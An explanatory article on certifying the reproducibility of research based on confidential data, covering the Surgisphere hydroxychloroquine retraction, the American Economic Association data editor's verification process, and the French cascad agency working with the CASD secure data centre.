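# Reproducibility certification of research that relies on confidential data

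## Why results from confidential data need an outside check

In reproducibility certification, someone who had no part in a study reruns its code on its data and states publicly whether the published numbers come out again. Academic journals, computer science conferences and a few specialised agencies offer such checks. They matter most for studies whose data readers may not see, such as tax returns, hospital records or a bank's transactions. Readers cannot redo the calculation themselves, as they could with some effort if the data were public, so they have to take the authors' word for the results unless an outsider with access has checked them.

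### Three ways to test one number

People often confuse the terms for three different tests, which an invented example can help distinguish. An economist gets permission to use a country's tax records and reports that women there earn 12.4% less than men of the same age and occupation.

A colleague runs the economist's code on the same tax file and checks whether the result is 12.4. This tests *reproducibility*, which means getting the same results by running the original code on the original data. Economists are converging on that definition, according to Pérignon's *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*. If the colleague gets 11.9, the economist may have corrected some records by hand without writing the step down, or pasted the table from an older run.

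Next the colleague tests *robustness*, which is whether a result holds under reasonable changes to the analysis of the same data. She keeps the tax file but leaves out part-time workers, counts bonuses differently, or compares medians instead of averages. The gap now varies between 8% and 15%. The economist's arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 12.4% depends a good deal on choices that another competent person might have made differently.

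*Replication* means testing a claim again with new data or independently made materials. The colleague might use tax records from a neighbouring country or run a new survey in the original country.

A result can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If the economist's code wrongly treats people on parental leave as having worked the whole year, rerunning it will repeat the mistake and produce 12.4 again, so the result will be reproducible but wrong. Reproducibility is the least demanding of these tests, but skipping it is a problem because if nobody can regenerate the 12.4, it is unclear what the robustness tests and the foreign data are supposed to confirm.

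### Why readers cannot see the data, and why asking rarely helps

*Restricted data* are data that researchers may use only under conditions and may not publish, because of privacy, contract or law. Typical examples are government files on individuals' taxes, income, employment and health. These files are unsafe to publish even without names, because a birth date, a postcode and a salary together often identify one person. Companies that share their records with researchers usually require a non-disclosure agreement. Some material is also dangerous to publish. For example, a test with questions about how to make a pathogen spread more easily could help someone who wants to cause harm.

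Many papers address the problem only by promising that the data are "available on request", and researchers usually don't keep that promise. In *Data sharing statements*, a study of clinical research papers, the investigators emailed 419 authors who had made it. Of these, 137 answered, and 43 were able or willing to share their data without further conditions. In *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*, Gabelica and colleagues looked at 1,792 papers with similar offers and got usable data from 6.9% of the authors. Knowing the person who asks seems to help. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* found that neuroimaging researchers were less likely to reply when they did not know the person asking.

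Some of this is neglect, but authors often had no right to promise to share restricted data. *Expanding the data Ark* describes an attempt to make the data behind highly cited social science papers public. In 21 cases the authors refused. Eleven cited legal or ethical constraints, and ten said that the data did not belong to them. Robert Kiley, head of open research at the Wellcome research foundation, told The BMJ that papers on private data should still indicate how others can get access, typically through a data access committee.

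Even if every author kept this promise, it would only provide access. It would not mean that anyone had run the code and compared the output with the paper, or that someone who found a mismatch would report it. An honest author bound by a contract also gives the same answer as an author with something to hide. This became a real problem in the spring of 2020.

### The Surgisphere case

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published an observational study of chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were then trying against Covid-19. It covered 96,032 hospital patients and reported roughly 30% excess deaths and more heart rhythm disturbances among those who took the drugs. The data came from Surgisphere, an Illinois company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. The records supposedly came from 671 hospitals on six continents, and only Surgisphere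 could access the database, Offord reported at the time in *Disputed Hydroxychloroquine Study Brings Scrutiny to Surgisphere*. According to a later commentary in *The BMJ*, not even Desai's co-authors had the data.

The effects were immediate. The World Health Organization (WHO) paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of Solidarity, its international trial of Covid-19 treatments. The British medicines regulator asked for all hydroxychloroquine trials in the country to pause recruitment, and France halted its trials and changed its treatment advice.

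Within days, 146 clinicians, statisticians and ethicists had signed an open letter to the authors and the journal, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson and colleagues, 2020), which listed ten problems. Some were ordinary statistical complaints, such as the analysis not properly allowing for how ill the patients were to begin with. Others concerned whether the figures could be true. The paper reported more hospital deaths in Australia than the whole country had recorded in the period. If its African figures were right, hospitals linked to Surgisphere, all with sophisticated electronic monitoring, had handled nearly 25% of the continent's Covid-19 cases and 40% of its deaths. When the critics asked for the data, the lead author, Mandeep Mehra, replied that agreements with governments, countries and hospitals did not allow sharing.

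*The Lancet* published a correction on 29 May. *Covid-19* (2020), in The BMJ, reported that, according to the correction, one hospital had wrongly classified itself as Australasian instead of Asian. The Australian count fell from 609 patients to 63. The correction also replaced an appendix table, which had shown matched and weighted data from a preliminary analysis when it should have shown the raw summary. *The Lancet* said the findings had not changed.

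The critics were not satisfied, and the most damaging evidence against the paper came from outside the dataset. Watson, a statistician who had organised the letter, recalled in Menzies' *Major research papers retracted over data controversy* that a colleague had contacted the large Australian hospitals and found that none had heard of Surgisphere. Ellis (2020), in *A peer-reviewed study that probably used fabricated data*, searched public information about the company and found five employees on LinkedIn, including two in sales or business development and two science editors, and an outside estimate of its revenue at $45,245. He guessed that connecting analytics software to one hospital's patient records would cost at least $300,000, and Surgisphere was supposed to have done it 671 times. He also relayed the statistician Thomas Lumley's point about the correction, that the relabelled hospital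 would have needed 546 Covid-19 inpatients by mid-April and that it is hard to think of one that had so many and would call itself Australasian.

Meanwhile Desai's three co-authors had, with his consent, commissioned an outside review. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) says the review was meant to establish where the database had come from, confirm that it was complete, and "replicate" the analyses (which here means to reproduce them). Surgisphere would not hand over the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an audit it had undergone, saying that this would breach client agreements and confidentiality. The reviewers withdrew, and on 4 June the three co-authors retracted the paper because they could no longer vouch for the data. A second paper, in *The New England Journal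 of Medicine*, was also based on Surgisphere data, and its authors asked the journal to retract it the same day, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. The WHO had announced on 3 June that its trial would resume.

### What a rerun would have shown

If Surgisphere had agreed, a reviewer would have had the full file and the original code. Only the last of the review's three aims was a rerun, and it would have settled less than one might expect.

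An outside check would have shown whether a file of 96,032 patient records and a working program existed. Someone who had made up the paper's tables would have had nothing to hand over, or would have had to forge records to match the results, which is laborious and easy to get wrong. A rerun would very probably have caught the wrong appendix table, since the code for the raw summary would have produced different figures from the printed ones. In their letter, the critics also said that the paper's margins of error looked too narrow, and estimated that the Australian one would have needed about twice the deaths reported. A reviewer could have seen whether the program computed those margins or whether they had entered the paper some other way.

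A rerun would not have caught the mislabelled hospital if the data file listed it under Australia. The code would have counted 609 Australian patients, as the paper reported, and the reviewer would have marked the figure as reproduced. A forger who had built a complete file of invented records would also have passed, because sound code gives the same results each time it runs on the same records. Nor would a rerun have addressed the complaint about how ill the patients were, which is a question of robustness, or the letter's complaint that the study had had no ethics review.

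A reviewer with access to the file could also have looked for duplicated patients or suspiciously regular values. Such checks are worthwhile, but they are separate from comparing output with a paper. To find out whether the hospitals had really supplied any data, the reviewer would have needed to see the client contracts and call the hospitals.

The rerun was perhaps the least of what the reviewers had asked for. The refusal of their request led to the paper's retraction. Mehra had already refused the critics' own request for the data, citing data sharing agreements, and the paper was not retracted then. The later refusal mattered so much only because the request came from a specific outsider who was bound to keep the data private.

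### A trusted third party

Ten months before the *Lancet* paper, a group of French researchers had proposed a standing arrangement for this kind of situation. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019), a short article in *Science*, starts from the problem that an honest researcher who works on confidential tax files cannot let journal referees see them, and so cannot show that the results are sound even when they are. An earlier conference abstract by some of the same people, *Research Reproducibility with Confidential Data* (Gadouche, Hurlin and colleagues), had called the certification of such results "certifying the uncertifiable".

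The bodies that produce confidential data accredit a specialised agency they trust to access data that readers cannot see. The agency runs the researcher's code on the researcher's data and reports publicly whether they produce the results in the paper. *Data police force will help clean up research*, a Times Higher Education article by the founders of one such agency, explains that the researcher can then attach the agency's certificate when submitting to a journal. Editors and referees still judge whether the method was sensible and the question worth asking.

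Readers still have to trust the certifying body, but it has no stake in the finding, and it has a reputation to lose because it would put its name to a great many papers. The scheme also prevents confidentiality from shielding bad papers. Once honest researchers can get a certificate without breaching their contracts, a ban on sharing data no longer fully justifies leaving a result unchecked.

The chloroquine paper supports the case for certification less well than it first appears to. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification*, by a French team, cites it as an example, as have other supporters of certification. In the French arrangement, the data come from the national statistical office, the central bank or a ministry, and the researcher plays no part in producing them. They are held in a secure data centre, where accredited users can analyse restricted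 data but cannot take them out. Surgisphere's data came from one of the paper's own authors. A certificate on a study of French tax records therefore owes much of its credibility to the tax authority, while a certificate on Surgisphere's file would have had no comparable source behind it.

Three kinds of verifier now do this work. At some economics journals, a data editor, usually with a small team of students, checks the code and data behind papers before publication, and may call on an outside verifier when a paper uses restricted data that the team cannot access. Computer science conferences appoint artifact evaluation committees, whose reviewers test the software and other materials ("artifacts") that accompany accepted papers and award badges to those that pass. Certification agencies such as cascad, founded in France in 2019, work for both authors and journals and specialise in data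 that others cannot access.

A similar problem has since arisen in the testing of artificial intelligence. Developers and government institutes test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. They publish the scores, and decisions about releasing a model may depend on them. Testers keep some of the questions and tasks secret because they could help someone cause serious harm, so outsiders can't check the scores, just as they couldn't check Surgisphere's death rates. The natural remedy seems to be for a trusted verifier to rerun the tests in private, but an AI model can give different answers to the same question, so even an honest rerun may not produce the same score.

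## How journal data editors check papers whose data they cannot publish

The American Economic Association (AEA) reruns the code behind more papers than any other learned society or journal. It publishes eight economics journals, including the *American Economic Review*. In 2018 it appointed Lars Vilhuber, an economist at Cornell University, as its first data editor, and since 2019 his team has done these reruns before the journals give final acceptance. Suppose the economist who found a 12.4% pay gap in tax records sends the paper to one of these journals.

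### What the author has to hand over

Papers that use restricted data must still follow the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*. Under this policy, authors normally deposit their data, code and instructions in a public repository before acceptance. In *Call for Papers and Other Announcements*, the association's secretary-treasurer, Rousseau (2026), told members that it had revised the policy in February 2026 to clarify what authors must archive and when it will make adjustments.

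The economist cannot deposit the tax file and must tell the journal so at submission. The economist must still publish the code, including the programs that turned the raw records into the file used for the analysis. The economist must also say publicly where the data came from and whom to contact, keep the data and code for at least five years after publication, and give reasonable help to anyone who wants to check the work. If the economist cannot meet one of these requirements, the data editor and the journal's editor can relax it. The article's acknowledgements then mention the exception, and the economist must still tell the data editor where the data came from.

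The data availability statement is the most useful document for an outside researcher because it explains how to get the same data, under what conditions, and how much money and time that would take. Authors generally may not offer data "upon request" if they would decide on the requests themselves. Many clinical researchers who made that offer did not keep it. *Reproducibility and transparency in academia, and implications for statistical agencies* (Vilhuber, 2026) sorts restricted data into four grades by how hard they are to get. At the easy end, a request takes minutes and brings an answer within days. At the hard end, researchers may have to travel to the data and raise substantial funds, and the data may no longer exist.

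Sometimes the code itself contains confidential information. Vilhuber's examples include the names of some variables in US tax databases and the random seed that a researcher used to anonymise identities. Blacking these out by hand leaves a program that no longer runs, so Vilhuber recommends moving them to a separate private file and publishing the rest. The questions and answers that accompany the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* apply the same idea to the whole project. Authors make one archive with the code and any publishable data, and a second, private one with the confidential data. They then unpack both into an empty folder to check that nothing is missing.

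### The rerun and the report

The check starts after the referees have judged the economics and the journal has conditionally accepted the paper. The economist uploads the package and fills in a form, which includes a question about whether the data editor or a designated outsider could see the confidential data privately. The data editor is handled as one more reviewer in the journal's submission system, according to *AEA*, a guide from Vilhuber's Labor Dynamics Institute at Cornell.

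Vilhuber, Son and colleagues (2022) explain in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* that the case then goes to the next available student, usually an undergraduate. The student first reads the paper and the instructions without running anything, and writes a preliminary report on whether the author has documented every data source, whether the code looks complete, and what software and computing time it needs. This can take a while, since some papers combine several dozen sources. The student and senior members of the lab may then discuss whether the lab can get the data without unreasonable delay, and whether someone else should take over.

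If the student can access the data, they run the code, following the author's instructions as closely as possible, and compare the output with the tables and figures in the paper. This can mean starting a single program, or overseeing dozens and repeating the steps the author did by hand. A more experienced student reviews the report, then Vilhuber reviews it before the author sees it. The student typically has a case for 10 to 14 days.

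Most reports call for changes, most of them small, such as adding a missing data citation or a folder that the code needs but does not create. If the code did not reproduce key tables, the author fixes the package and resubmits it, preferably to the same student. The AEA Data Editor's *What to expect next* explains to authors that once the package is acceptable, the data editor reports this to the journal's editor and the paper becomes "forthcoming". The journal's editor decides whether to publish, and can also accept a paper whose code nobody outside the author's team could run.

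According to the AEA Data Editor's latest count, the lab has received about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, and it now handles about 400 articles a year. The report count is probably imprecise. In April 2025, *Best Practices for Reproducible Science* (Vilhuber 2025) gave totals of 2,389 manuscripts and 4,440 reports. Every round of checking produces a report, so 400 more manuscripts are very unlikely to have produced only 30 more reports.

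So far 201 undergraduates have worked in the lab, each after about 20 hours of training. Their starting wage was $13.45 an hour at the beginning of 2022, which is low for people who can run statistical software. Cornell contributes computing time and tuition waivers for graduate students. Even so, the data editor expects the AEA to cut his budget in the coming years. Other journals are also struggling to pay for checks. Li (2026) reports in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* that when the data editor of *Management Science* resigned, he called the system unlikely to last. Since August 2025 that journal has charged $79 for each original submission to fund its checks.

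### Six routes to restricted data

To rerun the pay gap paper, someone other than the economist needs access to the tax file. The most direct way to provide it is a private, temporary copy. The author sends the data through a secure upload link, the lab runs the code, and the data editor then deletes the files. Authors who collected the data themselves can agree to this on their own if their participants' consent covers it. Otherwise the data provider has to agree, either in the original contract or when the author asks, and the AEA Data Editor supplies a sample request letter.

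Cornell may have to agree as well, because it employs the data editor, not the AEA. The university's standard non-disclosure agreement is the quickest to sign, and a provider that wants different wording may have to wait for the research contracts office. The rerun usually needs no separate ethics board approval, because it does not count as formal involvement in research, but some providers require it. Vilhuber (2023), in *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality*, describes signing a non-disclosure agreement for eBay's transaction data. The authors arranged the contact, but his access was then independent of them. The data editor cannot get a private copy if the contract forbids passing on the data and the provider will not make an exception.

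A contract that forbids sharing data with outsiders may still let authors add a research assistant, sometimes just by notifying the provider. AEA Data Editor Vilhuber points out in *NDAs, DUAs in the verification process*, a 2023 post about non-disclosure and data use agreements, that this assistant can be the journal's verifier. Whoever approves new team members has to consent, which may be a formality. This does not work if the contract covers only the staff of one institution, or if the provider objects. Toni Whited, the editor in chief of the *Journal of Financial Economics*, had publicly wished that such agreements would normally let third parties rerun results. Vilhuber replied that he had begun to see such clauses, but very rarely.

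Often the verifier can get the data under its own licence, because Cornell already subscribes to the database or can apply for access like any other university. It then needs only the provider's consent. Standard & Poor's, which produces the company database Compustat, even lets authors send extracts directly to the data editor because he is also a subscriber. But subscriptions to the same service may differ, and Cornell's once lacked the programming interface that an author had used.

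The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, was harder to obtain. Researchers outside Europe get only 95% of the sample, and Cornell could not agree to the legal terms even for that reduced version. In February 2022, after more than a year, Cornell had still not signed. Vilhuber had used the same survey from Canada without trouble for his thesis more than twenty years earlier. Providers can also stop granting access. The property company Zillow gave academics free real estate records for years, then stopped taking new requests in July 2021.

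If Cornell cannot access the data, a third-party replicator who already has access may be able to run the code, provided the replicator is willing and the rules on the data allow it. (The AEA uses the term "replicator" although the job is to reproduce results, not to replicate them.) For a paper using French customs records, Vilhuber turned to the certification agency cascad, which could access the data through a French secure data centre. The author had obtained the data through a private arrangement with the customs agency, and the two extracts differed slightly. The reproducibility check therefore became partly a test of replication and robustness, and the published appendix describes the result. The AEA uses third-party replicators about a dozen times a year, not always because the data are restricted. The difficulty is finding someone who has both access and time.

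The data custodian's staff can also run the code, so the data never leave the custodian. A replicator at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics did this for a paper that used precise locations from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which only US researchers may see. Vilhuber's team has run similar pilots with the World Bank and a German employment research institute. The custodian must agree to let an employee work on somebody else's paper. Academics often volunteer for such work, but government and international agencies cannot always spare people for it.

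The last option is for the verifier to log in to a machine already approved to hold the data. The University of California San Diego, Harvard Business School and Uppsala University, among others, have let the data editor's team do this. The team then runs the code itself, and may also get to use processors and software it doesn't otherwise have. The host has to open an account, and the data agreement has to allow another user. Vilhuber obtained this access for a paper on Swedish prison records, but the rules required him to be physically in Europe. He planned to do the check during a personal trip, but the Omicron wave of Covid-19 prevented the trip, and he never ran the code.

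All six routes are likely to fail when a company gave one researcher its data because somebody there knew and trusted that researcher. Getting access for a verifier depends on the same relationship, and if the contact has left the company, there may be nobody to ask.

### Keeping the author at arm's length

A third-party replicator may be a specialist in the same field who knows the author well. The American Economic Association's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* therefore requires that the replicator come from outside the editorial offices, have had no part in the project, and have disclosed any conflicts of interest. The replicator gets the package from where the data editor has put it and may not take any code or instructions from the author. The two may communicate only about specific steps needed to access the data, and the replicator must report any help received.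 The template email in the AEA Data Editor's *Protocol for Third-party Verifications* asks for a report within ten days.

Replicators may not phone or email authors, even when a call could solve a problem in five minutes. They have to test what readers will get, so everything has to come from the package. If the replicator of the pay gap paper finds a file missing and the economist emails it, the table may come out at 12.4 and the report may be favourable, but readers will download a package that still lacks the file. If the economist says over the phone to delete records with negative incomes before starting, the result depends on a step that no document mentions. An author could also send a different program from the deposited one, written to print the expected table. Cornell's students work under the same ban and communicate with authors only through the reports.

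The AEA sometimes accepts a less independent check. For a paper on prison data from Mississippi, a graduate student who had access through the author ran the code. Vilhuber admits that this was not fully independent, but it confirmed the results and found some minor problems.

A more serious gap is that the author usually supplies the data when the lab works from a private copy. The rules keep the author away from the replicator's code and instructions, but a rerun cannot show whether someone altered the records first. The discrepancy in the French customs case was noticed only because cascad used the data centre's extract instead of a copy sent by the author.

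### How many papers with restricted data get a rerun

In the year to November 2023, authors told the AEA 112 times that they might be able to arrange private access. After reviewing the conditions, the cost and its own resources, the lab pursued 86 of these offers, and it reached terms and got the data in 84 cases. Vilhuber's team also requested data directly from third parties 22 times. There is some overlap between the two counts, and a few of the 84 cases may have come from these direct requests. Either way, negotiations rarely failed once the lab started them. The count of offers leaves out authors who saw no chance of sharing the data.

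Figures for 2025 cover all papers. Vilhuber (2026), in *TRACE*, reports that his team assessed 384 papers, of which 62% used data with access restrictions, and that it obtained private access to "45% of the 62%". Of the roughly 238 papers with restricted data, the team could therefore check about 107 and had no private access for the other 131.

The 45% is a share of the papers with restricted data. If it were a share of all 384 papers, it would mean 173 checks, but Vilhuber's other 2026 talk supports the lower number. He said the lab had run the code for about two thirds of the roughly 3,000 articles it had reviewed since 2019. The 38% of papers with unrestricted data plus 45% of the remaining 62% comes to 66%, while the other reading would give 83%. The comparison is loose, because the two thirds covers several years and the lab can't run some code for lack of software or computing power.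 The 131 may also include a few papers that third-party replicators checked.

For most of these 131 papers, the lab can only do the part of the check that needs no data. Its students practise this during training on a paper that uses confidential Scandinavian registers. They check whether the author has described and cited all the data and whether the package seems complete, then write their report without running any code. Li, who would like authors to run their code on hardware that signs a record of the run, objects that exempting papers with proprietary data leaves their integrity unchecked. This is unfair as a description of the AEA's whole process, which exempts authors only from publishing the data, but it is true of the numbers, because students can't tell from reading even a well-documented package whether its code produces the published numbers.

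Checking 107 such papers in a year is nevertheless unusual. Vilhuber notes that the large reproduction projects published in *Nature* in 2026 could not access any restricted data.

Vilhuber also argues that the unchecked papers might be better than one would fear. Economists say that a monopolist behaves better when a competitor could enter the market, and he thinks a similar "threat of entry" keeps researchers careful. If others can later get the same data and run the same code, researchers have a reason to make sure the code reproduces their results. He suggests that one independent person with access, such as a data editor, may be enough. This is plausible, but he presents it as a hypothesis and offers no test of it. The argument would apply to the pay gap paper even if the lab never saw the tax file, because other researchers could apply for access to it. It would not apply to a company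 dataset that only one team will ever see. The AEA's policy used to require that access be "non-exclusive to the authors", but the February 2026 version no longer contains that phrase.

Vilhuber accepts that some attempts will fail. When he wrote his 2023 post, a provider was about to refuse an extension, and he said the refusal would not delay the rest of the check or the paper's publication. He thinks research on data that nobody can share may still be worth publishing, as long as readers learn about the restriction.

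### Synthetic data as a fallback

The Econometric Society's journals also run checks after conditional acceptance, according to its *Prepare and submit your replication package*. Slides from the University of Mannheim list the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Journal of Political Economy* as following the AEA's policy but having no data editor. Unlike the AEA, the *Journal of Financial Economics* and a few other journals require authors who cannot share their data to provide synthetic or simulated data instead.

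For the pay gap paper, the economist would make a file with the same columns as the tax records (sex, age, occupation, income) and fill it with data for invented people. A verifier could then run the whole program without seeing anybody's tax records. This would expose a missing file, an add-on that the author forgot to list, or a program that stops halfway.

Running a paper's code on synthetic data does not show whether the real records produce the published result. If the paper reports a pay gap of 12.4%, the synthetic run might give 3% or 20%, and the verifier still could not tell whether 12.4% is correct. Nor would the verifier notice a table pasted from an older run. The code can run on synthetic data even if the real data do not exist, so Surgisphere could have supplied a synthetic file and working code without having any hospital's records.

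## Certification agencies: cascad and similar services

A certification agency can arrange access to restricted data once and then check papers for any author or journal that asks. The best-known example is cascad, the Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data. Christophe Pérignon of the business school HEC Paris and Christophe Hurlin of the University of Orléans founded it in 2019 as a non-profit laboratory. The French National Center for Scientific Research (CNRS) and several universities and research institutions fund it. Full-time "reproducibility engineers" and part-time graduate students do the checks, and faculty members oversee them.

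The founders had previously run RunMyCode, a website where authors in economics and management post their code and data. Pérignon recalls that authors often left out something essential, in many cases because of copyright, a non-disclosure agreement or privacy concerns. Even when nothing was missing, other researchers regularly had trouble running the code. The founders concluded that somebody also had to run the posted files.

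### The data centre behind the certificates

For confidential data, cascad works with the Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD), a French public body. CASD is a secure data centre with data from 378 sources, and 742 institutions use it.

In *The Secure Data Access Centre (CASD)*, its director, Gadouche (2019), describes how researchers work there. Each researcher gets a small sealed computer, the SD-Box, and logs in with a smart card and a fingerprint. The data stay on CASD's servers. To take out even a table, researchers must submit it to CASD, whose staff usually check that it doesn't reveal anything about an individual person or company but never assess the quality of the research.

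To get access to CASD's data, a researcher first submits a project to the statistical secrecy committee (Comité du secret statistique), whose members include data producers and representatives of researchers. The committee considers the project's purpose, whether the data are relevant to it, and whether the applicants are researchers. The department that produced the data must also agree, and for tax data the budget minister makes the final decision. In *The Economics of Research Reproducibility*, Colliard, Hurlin and Pérignon (2022) put the wait for approval at three to six months. They add that some files, such as those of the tax authority, are open only to users based in France. Successful applicants then attend a training session at CASD's premises outside Paris.

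Before cascad, a journal referee who wanted to rerun a paper had to go through this whole process. According to Gadouche, no referee had ever had the time or resources to do so. Journals had little reason to seek accreditation either, because each published so few articles that used CASD data. Colliard and colleagues found 134 articles from 2016 to 2020 that acknowledged CASD data, spread over 91 journals, or about 1.5 per journal. An accredited agency can serve all of these journals.

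Sources differ on when the joint service began. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* gives 2019, while Pérignon dates the partnership to 2020. The dates probably differ because the regular service followed a one-year pilot, which Gadouche reports started in April 2019.

### One certification, step by step

Suppose the economist with the 12.4% pay gap used French tax records at CASD and wants a certificate before submitting the paper to a journal. The economist contacts cascad and provides the paper, the code and a readme file, while the tax records stay at CASD. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* requires the readme to name the researchers, the CASD datasets, the software, and the version of every software library. The code needs comments, and its variables must have the same names as in the paper, unless the economist supplies a glossary. In its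 *Guidelines for authors* (2019), cascad also asks how much memory and computing time the code needs and in what order to run the programs. If the code produces more results than the paper reports, the economist has to say where to find the ones that need certifying.

The certification also needs authorisation, usually from the statistical secrecy committee. The reviewer is a cascad employee whom the committee has already accredited, so the economist doesn't have to wait for a new person to get access. CASD then sets up a virtual machine, a simulated computer on its own servers, with the code and the required data. This machine is separate from the one the economist used, and the reviewer can access it only during the certification. The founders described it in Times Higher Education as a clone of the author's machine. Cloning it probably saves a lot of work, because Pérignon says rebuilding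 the author's computing environment is one of the hardest and slowest parts of the job.

CASD gives the reviewer the same raw records that the economist started from, which avoids the main weakness of the private copies that authors send to data editors. Any change the economist made by hand and left out of the code may therefore show up as a discrepancy.

After running all of the code, the reviewer compares every number in the paper's tables with the regenerated one, and checks the level, shape and position of the curves and points in the figures. This can be tedious because, as Pérignon notes, a surprising amount of research code still doesn't produce finished tables, so the reviewer has to find the right numbers in a long log of output. The reviewer describes every step and problem in a report and marks any discrepancies. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification*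 shows an example with the discrepancies highlighted in orange.

Finally, cascad sends the economist a certificate. The code and the article go into Zenodo, a public repository, unless the economist objects. CASD closes the virtual machine, stamps the programs and data, and keeps them in an encrypted archive for five years. The archive preserves a record of exactly what the reviewer ran, in case someone disputes the 12.4%.

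CASD says certification should take four weeks at most. It was free during the pilot, with a limit of one request per project, according to CASD's *call for projects*. Now cascad charges €500 per certificate. CASD covers the cost of the virtual machine for a project's first request and charges €2,000 for it on each later request. A project that produces three papers would pay €5,500 in all: €500 for the first certificate and €2,500 for each of the other two.

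Few researchers have used the service. CASD counts more than 30 certifications since the pilot. Its users published 134 articles in five years, or about 27 a year, so 30 certificates would cover little more than one year's output.

### What a certificate looks like

cascad's *Reproducibility Certificate* (2021) number 211 is for "Non-Standard Errors", a working paper by the finance scholar Albert Menkveld and many co-authors. They had 164 research teams test the same six hypotheses on the same data, and the paper measures and tries to explain how much the teams' results differed.

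The first page gives the rating, RRR, and defines it as "Perfectly reproducible". The second has a section for major concerns, marked as none, and one for minor concerns, left blank. A 32-page execution report follows. It first lists what cascad checked: five tables and five figures in the paper and 13 more tables in the online appendix, all generated by one Python script. It also gives the Python version, operating system, processor and memory of the computer that ran the script. It then shows each original table or figure followed by the reproduced version, so that readers can compare them for themselves.

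The data for this paper were shareable, and cascad downloaded them from a repository, as anyone who doubts the certificate can do. A certificate for the pay gap paper could have the same rating and pairs of tables and name the datasets and their versions, though the reviewer would presumably need CASD to clear any regenerated table before printing it. But readers could not download the data, and they could run the published code only if they gained access to CASD themselves. For most readers, the certificate would be the only evidence that the code produces the 12.4.

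This makes the verifier's independence more important, and certificate 211 is a slightly awkward example. In the same year, cascad reran the code of the teams in Menkveld's project. Its founders wrote up that work with eight of the nine authors named on the certificate, as the references in Pérignon show. Nothing suggests that this affected the result, and with public data any favour would be easy to expose. Still, the certificate doesn't mention the connection. The American Economic Association requires its outside verifiers to disclose conflicts of interest, and cascad could easily add a similar disclosure to every certificate.

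The certificate also covers only the version of the paper that cascad saw. The working paper is dated 23 November 2021 and the certificate 24 November. The *Journal of Finance* later accepted the paper, and papers often change a good deal before publication.

RRR is the highest grade, according to Gadouche and colleagues. A lower grade does not necessarily mean failure, since cascad tells authors that it will publish the certificate and files if the results are reproducible "with enough accuracy". The guidelines don't define enough accuracy, and certificate 211 doesn't list the grades below RRR. Readers who see a lower grade can check the execution report, which shows which numbers differ and by how much.

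### When a journal orders the check

If the author orders the certificate, cascad decides on the rating. Gadouche and colleagues planned for a referee who specialises in the software and an editor from the research field to make this decision together.

If a journal orders the check, cascad only writes a report, and the journal's data editor decides whether the paper can be published or needs another round of verification. Pérignon considers this crucial because an outside agency may not know the standards of the field. For example, if the rerun gives a pay gap of 12.3% instead of 12.4%, the cause could be a harmless difference between software versions or a sign that the author submitted the wrong file. Someone has to judge whether the difference matters, and the journal is responsible for what it publishes.

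Journals use an agency when it already has access to the data, can get temporary permission more easily, or knows software that the journal's team does not, or when that team is overworked. The American Economic Association first turned to cascad for restricted French data, but many of the checks it now orders involve data that anyone may share. In July 2023, Pérignon counted about 60 checks for the journals of the American Economic Association and Britain's Royal Economic Society, and in 2024 he put the number at about 80. No economics journal has yet handed over all its checks to an agency, although he thinks this could happen.

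The agency promises its best efforts, but it is not liable for damages if the research later turns out not to be reproducible. A ministry might base a tax reform on the pay gap paper, for example, and no agency could insure against that for €500. If cascad were liable, it would have to charge far more or refuse difficult papers, probably starting with those on confidential data. It does risk its reputation, and in HEC Paris' *Launch of the world’s first public laboratory dedicated to certifying the reproducibility*, the founders called trust their biggest challenge. cascad can't do the checks unless data producers trust it, and the checks are of little use unless journals do too.

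### Services inside and outside the institution

Like cascad, the Odum Institute at the University of North Carolina is an outside body that journals can commission to check papers. Colliard and colleagues mention its partnership with the *American Journal of Political Science*.

The World Bank has an internal service that checks its own research, and some universities do something similar. In an editor's note to Pérignon's article, Vilhuber contrasts cascad with Limor Peer's institution, which offers checks to its own researchers.

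An internal verifier may already have access to its employer's confidential data, and it can check a paper early, while the authors can still fix mistakes quietly. Its check is useful to the authors and their managers, but a sceptical outsider has more reason to trust an external verifier, because the internal one works for the institution whose name is on the paper. In the French arrangement, the data producer, the researcher and the verifier usually belong to different organisations.

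### What a check costs

Verifying a paper would cost $763 on average if twelve leading economics journals each had their own verification team, and $330 if they shared one. Pérignon takes these figures from his work with Hurlin and Jean-Edouard Colliard, an economist at HEC Paris. Colliard and colleagues explain the method in their 2022 draft, which covers ten journals and puts the cost with a shared team at €326 ($365) per paper. They call their estimates rough and base them on cascad's own experience.

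| Cost | Estimate | How often the team pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, software, online platform, administration, part of two editors' salaries | €50,000 | Once, spread over three years |
| Reviewer's work (10 hours at €15) | €150 | For every paper |
| Cloud computing | €11 | For every paper |
| Access to a restricted dataset | €5,000 | Once for every dataset |

The total is therefore €50,000, plus €161 per paper, plus €5,000 per restricted dataset. The authors assume that 40% of papers use restricted data and that each of these papers uses one of 50 datasets, picked at random. The expected number of datasets that a team needs for *n* papers is then

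50 × (1 − (49/50)^(0.4*n*)).

The ten journals publish about 1,815 papers in three years, and the team needs nearly all 50 datasets to check them. It spends €250,000 on data access, about €292,000 on the individual papers and €50,000 on fixed costs, or €326 per paper. If two teams split the papers, each has to buy its own computers and nearly all the same datasets, and the average rises to €491.

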